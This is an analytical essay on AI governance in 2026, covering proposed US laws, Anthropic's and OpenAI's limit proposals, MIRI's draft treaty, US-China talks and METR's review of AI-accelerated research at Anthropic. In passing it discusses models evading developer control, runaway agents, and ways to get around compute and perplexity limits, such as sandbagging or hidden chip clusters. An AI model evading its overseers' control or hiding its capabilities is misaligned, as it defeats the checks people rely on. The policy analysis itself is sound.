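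The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September, would make the prohibition permanent. According to WLRN, it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and those able to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The first part of that definition is hard to apply when a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis but do worse than a person at other work. A court would have to decide how many human abilities a system must match before the ban covers it.

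| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main requirement | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines for these models possible since August 2026 | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Withdrawal from the European market |
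| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not law | Evaluation by independent organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government standards and admit government evaluators | Yes, with emergency orders to halt |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | Do not develop or deploy superintelligence | Permanent ban |

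Congress may be too slow for any of these bills to help. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 even if the new Congress passed it on its first day and Trump signed it right away.

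A legislature can partly make up for its slowness by giving an agency general powers and letting it fill in the details as the technology changes. The SAFE AI Act does this, and its emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process for developers as well as strong oversight, but who runs the agency matters more as its discretion grows.

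That agency may also be poorly equipped. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, $300 million over three years, Broadband Breakfast reported. That is $100 million a year, about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the April rate, and the centre would have to compete with Anthropic and others for staff. The draft did include a strong penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

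Until Congress acts, federal policy depends on the White House accord, which Trump describes as "morally binding". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The White House can make such a demand much faster than Congress can pass a statute, but the president can drop it just as quickly.

### What Anthropic wants the law to require

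Anthropic has asked for increasingly strict rules. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the transparency laws the company had supported were no longer enough, and that the government should treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.

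Anthropic's framework from that month would have covered only developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic expected the computing threshold to become outdated because dangerous models will need less computing power over time.

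The bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices in the autumn set narrower limits on this power. According to CNA, the government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Automated research was no longer on the list. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and a federal judge would decide.

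Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection for companies, but the requirement of an imminent risk is harder to defend, because the danger from automated research may build up over several generations of models, none of which seems likely to cause deaths soon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

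1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block their training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
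5. Regulators block models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

The waiting period, the most original of these, limits how often AI can improve itself even if building a new model eventually takes no time. A company could complete at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. If each model also took 60 days to build, a 90-day wait would allow only two or three rounds a year.

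However, the wait applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a company could release a series of small improvements and use each one immediately. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed the wait. The regulator would also need access to the company's computing records to see which models the company's researchers were using.

Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds in the fifth principle. Mowshowitz welcomes required risk reports in thezvi but asks who will decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough, because a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little. The FAA comparison has the same difficulty, since engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI system will turn against its developers.

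Casar thinks the plan does too little. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he replied, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Others fear it would give the state too much power. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep newcomers out.

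Regulators can be captured, as Le Pogam argues, but some of the proposals include protections. A judge can review a halt. The June draft's audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, so legislators would have had a set date to check who had benefited. Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on fees from the companies they examine. Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

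A law that contained only what the industry already accepted would be one sign of capture. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Congress could probably pass those measures quickly, but large developers may support them because they cost little.

### OpenAI's shared limits

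OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that every frontier developer would agree not to cross until researchers could better monitor and understand AI. The proposal, published on 22 November, uses a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki considers this the best guide to AI progress because developers first train a model to predict text and then use other methods to bring out its abilities.

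Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores as the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming a natural logarithm, the third column converts them into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Average probability | Ability that Pachocki reports |
|---|---|---|---|
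| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | A later model | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68–0.70 | Expected next | 50–51% | Unknown |

A limit would have to be precise, because abilities changed enormously with only a small change in the score. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at each level, so a limit at 0.70 would be a guess. It would still stop developers before they entered a range where OpenAI expects surprises.

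The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki also lists the measure's weaknesses. Developers use different test data, and OpenAI's comes from its own internal code. Letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without improving its score, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build something much more dangerous. Developers would also have a reason to make their models seem less capable than they are. An outside evaluator would need to run the same secret test on every model and combine it with tests of what the models can do.

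The proposal is a conditional commitment, but most of its conditions are unspecified. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal. He did suggest what might allow developers to cross a limit, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. By publishing its scores, OpenAI also gave its competitors useful information, which put it at a small disadvantage.

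Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed limits on how far superintelligence surpasses human abilities. The limits could change as safety improves, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the two want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They also say common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones. This is the same argument as in the two-developer game, and it supports a law better than it supports another voluntary promise.

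### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A national law cannot bind developers in another country. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that is one of the most detailed plans for solving this problem. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped work towards superintelligence until it could continue safely, while people kept using existing AI applications.

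The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. It also bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how people used them.

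A rough calculation shows why the cut-off is so low. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a secret cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while one with 1,600 chips would need less than three weeks.

A limit based only on computing power would become less effective as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what once took 27 times as much, which is more than GPT-4 used. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or help people evade inspection. This ban would be much harder to enforce, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm without a large building or noticeable electricity use. Inspectors would have to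 rely partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The ban would also restrict the freedom of scientists who have never trained a large model.

Chips are easier to trace because very few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Under the draft, members would monitor new production and deny chips to countries outside the agreement. So the coalition needs the United States, China and the main countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but it could begin without most other countries.

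Finding the chips that companies have already sold would be a large task. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues write that Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on an earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips sent to Megaspeed. If a supplier's records of one customer are in dispute, inspectors would need to check a government's declaration of all the chips it owns.

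China might find the draft more attractive than Amodei's plan, which keeps the American controls on chip exports. Under the draft, both countries would accept the same limit on training, so the United States could no longer use its much greater computing power to pull ahead. But Americans could keep using better models than China's, and the United States would have to give up the advantage its current policy is designed to increase.

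**Enforcement.** Members could first put diplomatic and economic pressure on a country that broke the rules. If that failed, the draft would let them disable its AI hardware, by force if necessary. As with sabotage, a mistaken accusation could start a war, and a government could make a false accusation as an excuse to attack a competitor.

An agreement can reduce these dangers by separating the people who collect evidence from those who use force and by requiring several governments to approve an attack. But the United States and China would probably both refuse to join without a veto over enforcement, and a veto would let either one block action against its own secret project.

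The body that inspects data centres would need much less power than a world government, and it would not need a frontier model or an army. But it would know where the world's advanced chips were and what people were doing with them, so spies would try to infiltrate it, and a government that controlled it could quietly ignore its own violations. Joint inspection teams from rival countries would make both harder. MIRI's researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and that further progress in AI could make it ineffective.

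### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started to discuss much smaller steps on AI safety. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which is an easy aim for two rival states to share.

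Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel through which each side would alert the other to serious incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

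An alert between the United States and China could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack by the other. But the government sending it would have to admit that it had lost control of the agent, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a similar channel, which she compared to the Soviet-era "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

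None of this limits what either country can build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safety rules because he wanted to preserve the American lead. During the Shenzhen summit, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call is hard to interpret because the country that is behind gains most when the leading country slows down. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that he meant it.

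Shared testing methods could still help later, since two governments that measure danger the same way would find it easier to agree on a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972.

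## Helping without seeking power

Some people try to reduce the risk from AI without gaining authority over any company or government. Two criteria help identify this kind of work: it would still help if its creators never gained control over anyone, and their rivals would also be glad to have it. A better test for deception in AI models meets both because any developer can use it, whoever invented it. A plan to overtake other developers and then make them behave safely meets neither.

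| Work | Does it help if its authors control nobody? | Would rivals be glad to have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Yes, once a developer adopts it | Yes, especially if it costs little to use |
| Independent measurement | Yes, if people can see the results | Mostly, though the company measured may not be |
| Forecasting | Yes, if the forecasts are accurate | Yes, including those who want to win the race |
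| Public education | Yes | Yes if it informs people, no if it campaigns for one side |
| Defences that limit damage | Yes | Yes, apart from would-be attackers |

This is close to Ngo's advice to contribute without trying to "ensure" success. But work that pleases rivals is not necessarily safe, since they would also welcome a cheaper way to train frontier models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

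METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the work of a frontier company. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people.

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic's records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models to try them itself.

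To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast new models' scores rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access to it.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
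| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would exaggerate the change. The overall judgement therefore depends partly on evidence that METR has seen but the public cannot see. That judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can clearly grade the result.

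METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace, instead of twice, without AI's help.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is compatible with overall progress only doubling. Suppose a round of research takes 100 days, with 55 spent on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster and 45 waiting for training runs. With AI, the round still takes about 50 days.

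### What the review changed

The review corrected a public claim by Anthropic. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research greatly, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR could read, Anthropic was less certain, putting the central estimate just below 2 and accepting that the true figure could plausibly be higher, as Brinsa describes. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a plausible doubling as a threshold.

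METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise that report.

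Many readers of the report also concluded that AI would improve sooner than they had thought, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz also used the report to support the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

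An effect on Anthropic's behaviour is harder to find. Amodei announced the delay to the company's next model 25 days after METR published, and the Associated Press report on WPXI mentions both events but does not attribute one to the other. Anthropic had told investors on 26 October, before METR finished its work, that it was delaying a training run. METR's questions may have influenced discussions inside the company, but there is no public evidence that they did.

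METR could not compel Anthropic to do anything, and midway through the review the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things outsiders should monitor, along with AI's share of research and the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic published its own snapshot of these measures, but METR's review did not verify the allocation.

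### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One member of the team at Anthropic had declined a job offer there, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

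A more lasting problem is that METR needs companies to keep giving it access, which it acknowledged could be affected if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if METR refuses Anthropic's money, it still needs Anthropic's cooperation to study the company's unreleased models.

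Companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, though a source said Anthropic later became more open. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly and disclose any limits on access. If most developers accepted these terms, one that refused would attract suspicion, and evaluators would depend less on any single company's goodwill. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than these voluntary terms.

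An evaluator can avoid the problem by using only public information, since no company can then stop the study by withdrawing access. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), for example, fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

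But public data leaves out companies' unreleased models. Looking only at Anthropic's released models, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued as before. Data on recent unreleased models made that explanation less plausible and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Evaluators who want to know how fast a company is progressing now therefore have to rely partly on the company for data.

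### Findings that also speed up AI

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that speeding them up would worsen the risks METR is worried about. By the test above, rivals would have been too glad to have the evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the case for openness six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Publishing evidence also lets scientists take part who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from moving fast. It also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly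 evaluator.

METR's report falls short of that standard, and METR itself says that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish's reason is strongest for details of training methods that another developer could copy. It is weaker for measurements of how far progress has accelerated, which reveal less about how to achieve that acceleration. But competitors can learn even from the headline figure that using AI heavily in research speeds up progress, and some of them may respond by doing more of it.

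Safety research has the same difficulty. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, as a step towards aligning it. OpenAI later used this approach to turn a model that predicted text into ChatGPT, which helped start the commercial race.

Whether to publish a method that speeds up both safety work and the arrival of dangerous models depends on how much it speeds up each. Suppose researchers need six more years to make AI safe, but dangerous models will arrive in five, so safety will be 12 months late. If the method saves a year of safety work and brings dangerous models three months closer, safety will be only three months late. If it brings them 15 months closer, safety will be 15 months late. These figures are invented, and researchers rarely know the real ones. They can still favour work that helps people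 detect a dangerous model over work that mainly makes models more useful, and share the riskiest details with a few safety teams first.

### When credibility becomes power

An organisation can gain influence without ever seeking authority, because people trust it. METR is best known for a graph showing the length of tasks that AI can complete. To make it, METR times people on software tasks, records how often a model succeeds at each one, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have called this measure the best available benchmark for predicting when very capable AI will arrive.

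In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph's "discourse-shaping power" far exceeds its scientific value. A computer scores every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires working or competing with other AI agents. METR itself disclosed that the tasks differ from real work in these ways. Witkin also says that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative sample of people in METR's own circle, and thinks many experts accepted the graph because it fitted what they already believed.

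Part of this criticism applies to the 2026 review, which also measured progress on tasks that are easy to grade. But Witkin could make the case in detail because METR had published so much about its method. Outsiders can't do the same with the evidence Anthropic redacted, so they have to defer to METR's judgment or ignore it. Credibility gives experts more power when nobody else can check their work, even if they would prefer to publish it. Having several evaluators study the same question separately would reduce that power and show how much the answer depends on who is asked.

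### Limiting the damage

Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Software developers can repair security holes before attackers find them, health agencies can detect outbreaks earlier, and hospitals can prepare to work without their computers. These measures help whether the cause is a criminal, a hostile state or a runaway AI agent, so people can support them without agreeing on which danger is greatest.

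In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. If they are right, a society that starts early has time to prepare. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only tasks with checkable answers, so it does not contradict them.

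Resilience may not help against a system that can overpower every defence. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently rule out that recursive self-improvement will suddenly produce AI able to topple states or overpower humanity. Suppose an attack has to get through three independent defences and each stops 90% of attempts. Only one attack in a thousand succeeds, but an attacker that makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A sufficiently capable AI would do better, because it would learn from each failure and look for a route that avoids all three defences.

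Defences still raise the capability an AI needs to do irreversible harm. That gives people more time, and a failed attack by a weaker system may warn them about a stronger one. How much this helps depends on whether AI will have to keep working through human organisations. Kapoor and colleagues expect those organisations to set the pace of change, but an AI that could run its own factories and laboratories would not have to wait for anyone to adapt. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, though its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. That finding is little evidence of how quickly an AI could do without people.

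### Who has to act on the results

Resilience work needs the least permission from others. The maintainer of a program can fix it even if every AI company is reckless. Protecting a whole country takes public money and sometimes regulation, but not power over AI developers. The value of safety research and measurement depends much more on how developers and governments use them. Cotra wants far more published evidence, but also thinks reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require common technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders.

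In Grace's two-player game, each player's best choice depends on the chance that building causes disaster, so information alone is sometimes enough to make both stop. If researchers convinced both players that the chance was 95%, both would stop without any law. At 70%, each would do best to copy the other, so each would also need to know that the other had stopped. An evaluator could confirm this but couldn't make either player stop. At 30%, accurate information would lead both to build, even though most people sharing the risk would want them stopped.
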